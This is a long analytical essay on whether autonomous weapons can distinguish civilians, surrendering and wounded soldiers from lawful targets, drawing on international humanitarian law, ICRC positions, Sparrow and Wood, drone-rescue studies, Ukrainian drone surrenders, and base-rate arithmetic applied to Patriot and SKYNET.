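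It is difficult to say exactly how much harder look-alikes are. *ClusterMine* (2025) scored 86.0 out of 100 on one collection of near look-alikes and 95.9 on another, so the label "near" covers very different degrees of difficulty. Some collections are also faulty. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same photograph of an igloo among both the familiar and the supposedly unfamiliar pictures of a widely used benchmark, so a detector that correctly treats it as familiar is penalised. The paper also compared pictures by general visual similarity, and a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar ones also accepted between 93.7 and 99.3 per cent of the supposedly unfamiliar ones. This test is crude, and the best detectors do far better, but it shows that belonging to a different class has little to do with looking different.

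None of these experiments used military targets, so their percentages do not apply to weapons. But the errors did occur among look-alikes, as the theory predicts. For a weapon, those look-alikes are the people and vehicles most at risk.

### Facts the sensor does not record

A better network can learn to tell a dog from a cat in a photograph because a person can do so, but some distinctions depend on information that a photograph doesn't contain.

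Two men might stand on a hillside at dusk, each with a rifle over his shoulder. One is a lawful target who belongs to an armed group and is watching the road for it. The other is a civilian, a farmer guarding his goats against thieves. They wear the same kind of coat, carry the same model of rifle, and look in the same direction, so images from a drone above them would not show which man is the civilian.

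Software that works from the image must give both men the same score. If that score is above the threshold, it strikes the farmer, and if it is below, it misses the fighter. More pixels would only show the coats in finer detail. More training would not help either, because the correct label for this image is sometimes "fighter" and sometimes "civilian". Statisticians call what remains irreducible error: the error that even the best possible rule makes with the data it has. For any one image, it is

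smallest possible error = the smaller of (chance of a target) and (chance of a non-target)

Suppose that over a month the drone sees 100 men who produce this same image, 60 of them fighters and 40 farmers. Striking them all would wrongly hit 40 farmers, while sparing them all would miss 60 fighters. Striking everyone therefore produces fewer mistakes, with an error rate of 40 per cent rather than 60. But Article 50 requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, so the two kinds of mistake can't be weighed equally under the law.

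Missing facts about who is a fighter make both sparing civilians and hitting targets harder. A weapon that presumes people are civilians when in doubt spares every farmer on the hillside, but it cannot hit anyone. If being too cautious to be useful counts as a failure to hit, then hitting is the harder task here. But a commander who wants the weapon to find fighters among these men has to lower the certainty it requires before attacking. Once that threshold is low enough for the weapon to be worth using on the hillside, it strikes farmers, and no adjustment to the software will prevent it.

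A different kind of data would help, such as an intercepted radio call, several days of watching the same man, or word from somebody who knows whose goats they are. The error is irreducible only for a given sensor over a given time. Li and colleagues use "irreducible" differently, for errors that remain with the features a particular network has learned. Even the largest network in their comparison left more than 5 per cent of this error in a hard test of look-alikes. That error fell slowly as networks grew, whereas a larger network would not reduce the error on the hillside at all.

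Many cases in the law of armed conflict depend on what people intend. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. Although the theft looks the same either way, he remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, but may be attacked during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. The status of an object can also depend on what the enemy plans to do with it. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross may be a lawful target, even if it looks just as it did the week before.

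Military equipment usually doesn't pose this problem because its design shows its function. The design may not show which side a vehicle belongs to if both sides drive the same tank, but an army can track its own vehicles and fit them with identification devices, which civilians don't carry.

Suchman argued more broadly in 2016 that the common sense needed to tell civilians from fighters appeared to be beyond computers. That claim is now weaker, because software can describe a scene in words and draw sensible conclusions from it, and it may detect the goats. If the goats are in the picture, the two images differ and the error shrinks. The rest of the argument still holds, because software cannot infer a fact that left no trace in the data.

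### One hit against every strike

Even with good examples and informative data, the two tasks can come apart, because people judge them differently. Suppose a weapon is right 90 per cent of the time about tanks and equally right about tractors, and it meets ten of each. If its errors are independent of one another, then:

- the chance of hitting at least one tank is 1 − 0.1^10, or practically certain
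- the chance of sparing all ten tractors is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent

The weapon is equally accurate on both classes, and there are ten of each. The odds differ only because the mission requires it to hit one tank but spare all ten tractors. If it had to hit all ten tanks, its chance of success would also be 35 per cent. A warship facing a salvo of missiles is in the same position. Real errors, however, are rarely independent. A weapon that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably mistake others of the same model. This raises the chance of sparing all ten above 35 per cent, but it also means that when the weapon does fail, it is likely to strike several.

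The law does not require an attacker to find every target, but its prohibitions protect each civilian separately, so hitting nine tanks does not excuse an attack on a farmer. One fair objection is that this is a difference in the standard people apply, which they could change, and is not evidence that civilians are harder to recognize.

The ICRC's demand that users assess every possible strike when they activate a weapon fits this standard. The assessment must also allow for foreseeable changes while the weapon is active, such as a road filling with refugees. In the ICRC's view, an attack with a weapon meant for troop carriers is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off, or if the user does not know what else, if anything, could set it off besides enemy vehicles. In effect, this leaves the open-set problem to the commander, who must think of civilian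 objects, such as a harvester, that the designers left out of the training data.

The ICRC, which is campaigning for a treaty, speaks of reasonably foreseeable changes and of a user who can be "reasonably satisfied". This is less strict than a literal demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful, which would rule out every weapon because none has an error rate of exactly zero. Under the ICRC's wording, a commander has to rule out the mistakes a careful person would anticipate, but a freak accident does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Sparing civilians still differs from hitting targets, because the commander only needs a reason to expect some hits but has to consider each foreseeable kind of wrongful strike.

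### When a narrow profile is enough

Designers can avoid much of this problem by giving a weapon a narrow enough target profile, so that it does not have to recognise civilian life in all its variety. They do not need photographs of the world's harvesters, for example, to build a weapon that responds only to the signals of one type of air-defence radar.

The argument for symmetry holds when the target has a signature that no civilian object shares. The ICRC gives the example of a type of enemy submarine, whose sound, shape and direction of travel make it unlikely that a merchant ship will trigger the weapon. In Fang and colleagues' terms, a wide gap separates the target from everything else. The designer can draw the line almost anywhere in that gap, and the weapon will accept the natural variation among submarines and still reject every merchant ship. Sparing civilians may even be easier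 than hitting the target in this case, because a submarine can escape by staying silent, while a merchant ship is safe without doing anything.

A target profile fails where civilians and targets share a signature, as when soldiers and fleeing families use the same kinds of utility truck. A designer can narrow the profile to one model, colour and speed, but each condition excludes soldiers as well as families, and the families who still fit the profile look exactly like the soldiers who do. Narrowing helps as long as the new condition separates the two groups. Once they overlap completely, it only reduces the number of vehicles of both kinds that the weapon strikes.

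With learned profiles, a designer may also believe that a network's profile is narrow when it is not. Hughes, then a doctoral researcher in law at Lancaster University, examined deep learning for target recognition and concluded that its use could comply with the law only in some very narrow circumstances. He recommended keeping it out of target recognition in fully autonomous weapons unless designers could make it explainable and sensitive to context. This may be too strict for tanks in an empty desert, which differ so much from their surroundings that even an imprecise profile can separate them. The recommendation is harder to dismiss in a town, where targets and civilian objects are more alike.

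Most of the things an army would like to attack fall between the submarine and the utility truck in how distinctive their signatures are, and people are near the truck's end. A uniform is the closest thing a soldier has to a signature, but as Suchman noted, many fighters do not wear one.

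## People whose protection changes with their conduct

Soldiers still wear their uniforms after they surrender or collapse from their wounds. The law then protects them from attack, but they still match a target profile based on the uniform. Civilians lose their protection when they join the fighting and regain it when they stop. A weapon can therefore correctly identify someone as a soldier or a civilian and still strike unlawfully, because protection depends on what the person is doing at that moment.

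### Raised hands and white flags

Under Article 41 a surrender must be clear, but Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, found that treaties and military manuals rarely explain what makes one valid. He derived a three-part test from the practice of states:

- The soldier does something positive that clearly shows an intention to stop fighting.
- The enemy can reasonably notice the offer in the circumstances.
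- The soldier submits unconditionally to the captor's authority.

Under the first condition, a soldier who merely stops shooting has not surrendered. On land, soldiers usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising both hands, but the ICRC points out that no method of surrender is generally agreed in law. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC also warns that an autonomous weapon's sensors may produce similar readings for a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands and one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

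An attacking drone should usually be able to tell those two movements apart if its picture is sharp enough, but it may not get such a picture until it has almost no time left. In the drone camera described earlier, a 90-centimetre rifle seen from 100 metres is about eight pixels long and less than one pixel thick, and a hand is about one pixel wide. At 20 metres, the rifle is about 40 pixels long and the hand about four pixels wide. A drone diving at 30 metres per second covers the last 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. A better lens would show the hands sooner, but the soldier may not raise them until later in the dive, so the weapon has to keep checking as long as it can still turn away.

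### A man lying on the ground

Under Article 41, a wound protects a soldier only if it leaves them unable to defend themselves. A soldier with a shattered leg who keeps firing remains a lawful target, but one who lies still with no visible injuries may be unconscious and therefore protected.

The observable cues that a soldier is incapacitated are posture, movement, blood and whether he is holding a weapon, but none is conclusive. A soldier lying face down beside a rifle may be unconscious, taking cover or waiting in ambush. A thermal camera is little help, because an unconscious man is about as warm as one lying in wait. Watching for movement is also of limited help, because a soldier in ambush tries to keep still. Movement can also mislead. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment, which could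 look like an advance.

### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians lose their protection by participating directly in hostilities. Additional Protocol I does not define direct participation, but ICRC guidance from 2009 sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

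A civilian who fires at soldiers clearly meets these conditions. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood lists less visible acts that can also qualify, including acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs. A better camera would not show whether a man on the phone is reporting troop movements or calling his wife.

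It is also hard to tell when participation has ended. A villager who joined a firefight for an hour regains protection after leaving it, but the enemy may at any time attack a member of an organised armed group who has a continuous combat role. If the two men walk home together unarmed, only the group member is a lawful target, even though both are behaving in the same way.

Poor sensors affect civilians and soldiers differently. Under the presumption of civilian status, an attacker in doubt must hold fire, but the presumption does not cover a soldier in enemy uniform, who is a lawful target until something shows otherwise. A weapon that followed these defaults and had poor sensors would therefore fail to attack many lookouts who were lawful targets, but it would also kill soldiers it should have spared, because it did not detect their surrender or wounds.

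### Sparrow on recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that machines can tell a tank from a car, and asks whether they would recognize that the tank's crew was surrendering. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, since people can. But he expected this to remain difficult for decades, for two reasons.

One difficulty is perceiving what a soldier is doing, which is harder than finding him. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This could work well for finding soldiers, but one who had just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit the profile.

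The other reason is that signs of surrender depend on context. They vary between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow argues that a weapon has to recognise an intention behind the sign. He distinguishes three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third matters because surrender takes effect by being expressed, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. People are very good at reading one another's intentions, and Sparrow thought it would be extremely challenging to build a machine that came close. Soldiers may also feign surrender, which makes the task harder still.

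Sparrow offers three standards for how reliable a weapon should be. It could match what soldiers actually achieve in war, match what they would achieve with every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. He does not choose between them, but he doubted that machines would soon meet even the lowest standard in many settings. That doubt is now partly out of date, because computer vision has improved greatly since 2015. The argument about context has held up better, though software that can describe and interpret a scene has weakened it too.

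Some kinds of surrender are easier to recognise. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes out on deck. Sparrow thinks machines might learn these signs, and in combat between aircraft the problem hardly arises because there is no widely agreed way to surrender. Still, the tank example qualifies the claim that sparing civilians and hitting tanks are one task, because software that recognises every tank also needs a separate ability to detect that the crew has surrendered.

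Sparrow also considers how long a weapon operates without supervision. When a weapon is on a "tight leash", its user can see the few possible targets, checks that none is surrendering, and launches the weapon, which strikes soon afterwards. He compares this to a torpedo, which may travel for up to forty minutes. If the ship surrenders after the launch, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime. A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for a long time and strikes targets that its user has never seen, so no person has checked whether they are surrendering. Sparrow is undecided about such weapons. If the chance of striking a surrendered target is low enough, he thinks a user might accept responsibility for it, but he still has the intuition that launching the weapon would be wrong.

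A designer could avoid most of the problem by letting the weapon attack only people who are firing. But soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon came near, as they would be entitled to do. The weapon could still usefully keep them from firing, but it could not attack troops moving into position.

### General profiles and the denial of quarter

The ICRC notes that a commander does not know in advance who will set off a strike, or when, so the target profile would have to determine whether that person is surrendering. It considers a general profile unlikely to manage this, because people can show that they are out of the fight in too many ways to list. It concludes that users must limit these weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. Warships and radars fit this condition much better than people, whose status can change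 within seconds. This is one of the ICRC's reasons for proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A separate rule, Article 40 of Additional Protocol I, may also apply. It forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. A commander might, for example, send fifty drones, each programmed to strike anyone in enemy uniform, against a platoon of thirty. The first twenty strikes kill eight soldiers and wound twelve so badly that they cannot defend themselves. The other ten throw down their rifles. All twenty-two survivors are now protected, but they still fit the target profile of the thirty remaining drones.

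The ICRC argues that using weapons like these may deny quarter in some circumstances, especially in swarms or on a large scale. The commander in the example may not want to kill everyone, so Sparrow asks whether the rule obliges armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it intentionally. If it only forbids intentional denial, the commander might escape blame. But Article 40 covers how an army fights as well as its orders, and a commander who knows that the drones cannot recognise surrender can foresee the result.

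### Wood's reply

Wood argues that the critics demand more than the law does. Article 41 protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so the soldier must make that intention plain, and the other side has no duty to discover it. Recognised signs of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising both hands, also remove the ability to do harm. Someone who shouts "I surrender" and goes on shooting gains no protection. Wood concludes that a weapon needs to recognise certain patterns of behaviour, not read minds, and that machines can do this. As evidence he cites reports from 2015 that some South Korean sentry guns could call on people to surrender and recognise several signs of it.

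For wounded soldiers, Wood relies on the words "should be recognised". Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, but a helicopter crew or an artillery team cannot, and the law does not expect them to know what the infantry know. Under the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, commanders are responsible for how they judged the information reasonably available to them at the time. Artillery is not unlawful just because its crews cannot see who is wounded, and Wood sees no reason to treat autonomous weapons differently.

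When fighters wear no uniform, Wood recommends treating everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in hostilities. A weapon could check whether a person is armed and whether they are aiming at its own side's soldiers or at protected people. A cautious design would not attack lookouts or supply carriers without conclusive evidence against them. It would miss many lawful targets but would seldom strike protected people.

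Wood's first point is a good answer to much of Sparrow's argument. If the law requires only a clear sign, the weapon does not have to identify the three intentions behind it. It must still recognize which signs are clear, and the disagreement over white flags shows that this can depend on who is waving the flag and who is watching. The advice about fighters without uniforms is also sound, but it makes sparing civilians easier by giving up most of the less visible targets. An army that also wanted to attack those targets would still have the problem of distinguishing the lookout from the man calling his wife.

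### Whether poor sensors excuse the user

Wood denies that an army could reduce its duty to spare the wounded by buying worse cameras, even if that duty depends on what an attacker can see. He writes that a system's limitations are neither a justification nor an excuse, and that they determine where its user may deploy it. He also accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy would breach Article 40. Autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight. Otherwise their users must deploy them in ways that avoid the problem, for example by limiting them to a single strike, so that no second strike can kill people wounded by the first.

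This seems right, because the information available to commanders includes what they know about the weapon. Someone who launches a drone that cannot detect surrender may not know that a particular soldier has given up, but does know that the drone would fail to detect it. The choice of weapon is therefore one of the circumstances that bear on whether the soldier "should be recognised" as out of the fight.

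The comparison with artillery also has limits. A gun crew fires at a position, whereas a drone that hunts people selects one person at a time and may have a camera pointed at them. This makes it more like a remotely piloted drone, whose operator can see raised hands on a screen. If an army replaces the operator with software that ignores raised hands, it has chosen not to use information that is still in the image.

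Wood also suggests, less convincingly, that proportionality will help decide when an army may use a weapon with very limited sensors. But the proportionality rule in Article 51 weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, and it does not mention wounded or surrendering soldiers. Articles 40 and 41 protect those soldiers, and they do not allow a commander to trade that protection for military advantage.

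Wood's concessions bring his position closer to the ICRC's. Both oppose using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender where it is likely to encounter soldiers who are giving up. Wood believes this still leaves realistic uses against people, such as a single strike on a defended position, but the ICRC finds such uses difficult to imagine.

### What rescue software can recognise

The nearest published measurements come from research on helping injured people. *Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (Arai, Iwata and colleagues, 2023) uses drone footage of staged disasters, filmed from heights of 10 to 50 metres at a robot test site in Fukushima, Japan. Twenty extras played victims, rescuers and passers-by. The researchers trained software to sort people into four groups and tested it on a scenario left out of the training. One version used short clips of 16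 images, and the other a single image from each clip.

The measure was recall, the share of people in a group whom the software correctly places in that group. Random guessing among the four groups would give about 25 per cent.

| Group | Recall from clips (%) | Recall from single images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for help | 93 | 85 |
| Safe | 84 | 85 |
| Evacuating | 51 | 50 |
| Unable to move without help | 47 | 40 |

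Calling for help usually involves waving, which few other people at a disaster do. This result supports Wood, because a soldier who wants to surrender can also choose a distinctive gesture. But recall does not measure how often other gestures are mistaken for calls for help, and the extras had no reason to raise their arms to throw a grenade or shoulder a rifle.

The result for people unable to move is more worrying, because the software often confused them with onlookers standing still and classed them as safe. A weapon could similarly mistake an unconscious soldier for one keeping still on purpose. Clips helped somewhat by showing that the injured were not running away, but they could not show why someone was motionless. Arai and colleagues suggest adding information about where people are in relation to the danger, which would give the software some of the context that the ICRC says target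 profiles lack.

*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British project closer to the battlefield, a system to help medics decide which casualties need attention first. Healthy young cadets acted out six scripted actions under a drone. Four represented injury (an injured arm, an injured head, limping, and walking then collapsing), while crawling and running represented uninjured soldiers. The system identified 85.7 per cent of actions correctly when it combined video with data from chest sensors that measured the cadets' heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. With video alone, accuracy was 71.4 per cent, and a weapon would not have chest-sensor data from an enemy soldier.

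Even these figures are uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues report accuracies for different versions of the system, and all but one are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the test set was very small. If it contained seven examples, the difference between 71.4 and 85.7 per cent would be one example. The two best versions recognised limping, collapsing, running and crawling every time, but one misclassified the arm injury as a collapse and the other misclassified the head injury as an arm injury.

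Even a perfect score would not show that software can identify who is legally protected, because a soldier who limps or holds an injured arm may be able to fight and so remain a lawful target. Of the six actions, only collapsing comes close to meeting the test in Article 41, and a soldier who has fallen may still be able to shoot. Neither study included anyone surrendering or lying in ambush. The studies show that software can recognise some distinctive behaviour from the air, but not how often a weapon would spare people who are out of the fight.

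### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to drones operated by people. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes Ukraine's procedure for Russian soldiers. A soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and faces the drone with both hands raised. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender, and the soldier then follows it to Ukrainian troops.

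Lawyers have long disagreed about whether ground troops can surrender to an aircraft, since its crew usually cannot take prisoners. In Iraq, an American helicopter crew killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people cannot surrender to an aircraft. If that advice were correct, an autonomous drone might not need to recognise surrender either. In their article, two military lawyers reject such a general rule and think the answer depends on the circumstances. They compare the Ukrainian drone operator to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners. Sparrow adds that if nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon, sending one to hunt over a wide area would amount to denying quarter.

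More than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered with the help of drone units in the winter of 2025–26, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units*. In December, operators noticed a house with signs in its windows asking them to take the occupant prisoner. In January, four soldiers came out of a dugout after hearing instructions from a loudspeaker on a drone. The same month, three others surrendered to a remotely piloted ground robot near Lyman, probably the first recorded surrender of its kind, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation.

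These are one side's reports of its successes, with no count of the soldiers who died trying to surrender. The ministry also counts 88,898 Russian soldiers "eliminated" by drones that winter, or nearly 900 for each one who surrendered. Still, the cases show that a drone's camera can capture enough for a person to recognise surrender, even in a form that designers would be unlikely to include in a target profile, such as a sign in a window. Better software could therefore help here, although it could not identify the farmer on the hillside from an image that fits a fighter equally well. In several cases, though, the operators also gave instructions and waited to see whether the soldiers followed them.

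Operators have also spared wounded men. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* recounts how, in 2024, a Ukrainian crew found a wounded Russian whose unit had abandoned him, dropped him water and a note, and guided him to soldiers who arranged treatment. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine’s 31st Brigade* describes a crew ordered to attack two soldiers in the village of Novosilka. A first drone strike injured one of them, who was hiding in a basement. On a second flight the operators saw him, presumably in the same uniform, signalling with his hands that he wanted to surrender, and they took him prisoner.

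## How base rates turn a small error rate into many wrongful strikes

A drone crew watching one basement can take time to assess the man inside, but an autonomous weapon searching a town may examine thousands of people, nearly all of whom the law protects. Even if it rarely misidentifies anyone, it may strike more protected people than targets. How often this happens depends on the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything the weapon examines.

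### From error rates to precision

A weapon might recognise 90 per cent of targets and wrongly class 1 per cent of protected people as targets (its false-positive rate). Engineers can measure both figures in a test, where they know who is a target. A commander also needs to know the weapon's precision, the chance that a person it classes as a target really is one.

Suppose the weapon examines 10,000 people in a district, and 100 of them are valid targets, so the base rate is 1 in 100. It recognises 90 of the targets. It also wrongly classes 1 per cent of the 9,900 protected people as targets, which makes 99. If it strikes everyone it classes as a target, it strikes 189 people, of whom 90 are valid targets. Its precision is 90 ÷ 189, or about 48 per cent, so more than half of its strikes are wrongful even though it classes 99 per cent of protected people correctly.

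The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of targets that the weapon recognises, and f is the false-positive rate. The numerator represents the targets that the weapon correctly classes as targets, and the denominator adds the protected people it wrongly classes as targets. The table applies the formula to the same weapon in four settings, each with 100 targets.

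| Base rate | People examined | Targets hit | Targets missed | Protected people struck | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |

The weapon misses 10 per cent of targets in every setting, so a commander who looked only at the targets it finds would see no difference between the settings. The risk to each protected person it examines also stays the same, at 1 per cent. But the number of protected people it examines for each target rises from one to 999. In the last setting, a drone with a single warhead would strike after examining about 92 people on average, and 11 times out of 12 it would strike a protected person.

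Getting better at recognising targets hardly helps. If the weapon found every target in the district, its precision would rise only from 48 to 50 per cent, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 65 per cent. To find the false-positive rate needed for a precision P, we can rearrange the formula:

f = (b × r × (1 − P)) ÷ ((1 − b) × P)

For 99 per cent precision at a base rate of 1 in 100, this gives a maximum error rate of 0.00009 ÷ 0.9801, or about one error per 11,000 protected people. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the weapon could make only about one error per 110,000. Finding 90 per cent of targets is probably enough to make a weapon worth using, but in a town, correctly identifying 99 per cent of protected people is nowhere near enough to spare them reliably. Engineers would also need a very large number of trials to show that a weapon's error rate was low enough.

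Confidence scores can hide the problem. Suppose that designers test the software on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and find that 99 out of every 100 objects with a score of 0.99 are targets. The district has 99 non-targets for every target, so about 99 non-targets will receive that score for every 99 targets that do. An object with a score of 0.99 then has only about an even chance of being a target. Designers can correct the scores if they know the base rate, but a commander sending a weapon into a town seldom knows how many fighters are there.

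Police have had the same problem with face recognition. A post on the ICRC's blog, *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, reports figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from British police forces. On average, 95 per cent of the software's matches to wanted people were wrong, and at London's Notting Hill Carnival 98 per cent were. The software could still have misread only a small share of the faces it scanned. If it had scanned 100,000 faces at the carnival and produced 100 matches, 98 of them wrong, it would have misread fewer than one innocent face in 1,000. Newer software makes fewer errors, but the same arithmetic applies.

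### Looking at the same person again

The table assumes that the weapon examines each person once. A drone circling over a street may analyse several images a second, and each image is another opportunity for a mistake. If the errors are independent and the weapon strikes as soon as one image exceeds the threshold, then:

chance of striking a protected person within n looks = 1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the weapon has mistaken a given civilian for a target at least once is about 10 per cent after ten looks and 63 per cent after 100. The chance that it is still missing a given target falls to one in 1,000 after three looks. More time over the street therefore makes the weapon more likely to hit its targets, but also more likely to strike civilians. In the district with one target in 100, looking at everybody ten times instead of once would reduce precision from 48 to about 10 per cent.

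A designer can use the same images to protect people by requiring the weapon to class someone as a target on two separate looks before it strikes. If the errors were independent, it would wrongly class only one protected person in 10,000 as a target, and its precision would rise to almost 99 per cent. It would recognise 81 per cent of targets rather than 90, a reduction many commanders would probably accept.

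Errors about the same person are seldom independent. A farmer with a long tool over his shoulder looks much the same in one image as in the next. In the extreme case, the weapon misreads the same 1 per cent of protected people every time and is always right about the others. It would then strike the same 99 protected people in the district whether it looked once or 100 times. Requiring a second look to confirm the first would save none of them and would make the weapon miss more targets, so precision would fall slightly, to 45 per cent. Even if only a tenth of the errors were persistent, two looks would give a precision of about 88 per cent instead of 99. A second sensor of a different type may help more than a second image, unless the farmer resembles a fighter on both.

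Errors can also fall mainly on one group. The ICRC blog's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) warns that unrepresentative training data may lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. Suppose that men of fighting age are a quarter of the protected people in the district and that all of the weapon's false positives are among them. The average false-positive rate of 1 per cent is then 4 per cent for these men and zero for everyone else. If all the women, children and old people leave, the weapon still strikes the same 99 men. Its precision stays at 48 per cent even though the base rate rises from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent, which would normally improve precision. Moving civilians away improves precision only if the weapon would have mistaken some of them for targets.

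### Where base rates favour the weapon

Some settings contain few protected people or objects. Hardly any civilian vessels travel deep under the sea, so an anti-submarine weapon operating there will rarely encounter one it could mistake for a target. During a heavy missile attack, most of the fast objects approaching a warship may be missiles. On some front lines, nearly all civilians have fled.

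Suppose the weapon examines 10,000 people on such a front line, of whom 9,900 are valid targets. It hits 8,910 of them and strikes one of the 100 protected people, so its precision is 99.99 per cent. It now makes most of its mistakes when it holds fire. Of the 1,089 people it classes as non-targets, 990, or 91 per cent, are targets.

This supports the view that hitting and sparing are two sides of one problem. Bayes' rule applies equally to both classes, so the weapon will have trouble reliably picking out whichever class is rare. But wrongly classifying someone as a target may kill a protected person, while wrongly sparing someone lets an enemy soldier fight on. A commander who knew that ten out of eleven spared people were enemies might be tempted to lower the threshold or to attack them anyway, even though the remaining one in eleven would be medics, villagers and wounded soldiers whom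 the weapon had correctly recognised.

A weapon can also have high precision while completely failing to spare protected people. Suppose that the 100 protected people on the front line are all soldiers who have surrendered or been badly wounded, and that the weapon recognises soldiers only by their uniforms. It will probably strike about 90 of them, the same proportion as for other soldiers. Its precision is still 99 per cent (8,910 ÷ 9,000), because there are so many valid targets. Any fair assessment of how well a weapon spares people therefore needs its false-positive rate for each kind of protected person as well as its precision.

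The base rate can fall during an attack. Suppose 100 soldiers and 100 villagers are in an area, and the errors are independent. On its first pass, the weapon hits 90 soldiers and one villager. On its second, it hits nine of the remaining ten soldiers and about one more villager, so its precision is 90 per cent. By the third pass, only one soldier is left among 98 villagers, and precision falls to 48 per cent. If some of the soldiers it hit were wounded rather than killed, precision will be lower still, because they are now protected people who look like targets. A commander's estimate of the base rate could therefore be correct at activation but badly wrong an hour later.

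During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the design of Patriot, a ground-based missile-defence system, did not match the base rate it faced. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the U.S. Department of Defense, investigated the system's performance. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly succeeded each time. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. In two incidents, Patriot batteries misidentified coalition aircraft as missiles and fired at them, killing three crew members.

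Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The error rate per observation must have been far lower, because there were about 60 Patriot units and the panel put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even so, friendly aircraft were the targets in two of the eleven engagements the panel describes. The panel also found that the devices for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and crews trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) reports that in one of the incidents the crew had about a minute to overrule the system and did not. The victims were coalition airmen rather than civilians, but the same arithmetic applies to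 airliners.

Many recent wars have had unfavourable base rates on land. The ICRC blog's post on bias points out that fighters without uniforms often move through and hide among civilians, and that massed armies rarely meet on a battlefield. The war in Ukraine is a large exception, because few civilians still live along long stretches of the front line.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

People have applied base rates to two real systems that searched for individuals in large populations, though neither was an autonomous weapon. The first, SKYNET, was a U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) program that used phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Much of what is public about it comes from a slide presentation dated June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015).

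The software measured 80 features of people's phone use and travel. The agency had phone identifiers for only seven known couriers. It tested the software by leaving out one courier at a time, training on the rest, and checking whether the software could pick out the omitted courier from 100,000 random phones. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

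The reported 0.18 per cent is therefore a false-positive rate, so the base rate applies. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) multiplied it by 55 million people and estimated that about 99,000 might be wrongly flagged. The multiplication is correct, but the slides count phone identifiers rather than people, and one person may have several. The slides also contain no evidence that the NSA flagged 99,000 phones. The agency ranked the phones and reported on the top 500. It had also reduced the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent by adding training examples, which would still mean about 4,400 wrongly flagged phones.

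Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a threshold that missed half of them would find 500. Precision would then be about 0.5 per cent at the higher false-positive rate and 10 per cent at the lower one. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.008 per cent, nine out of ten flagged phones would belong to somebody else.

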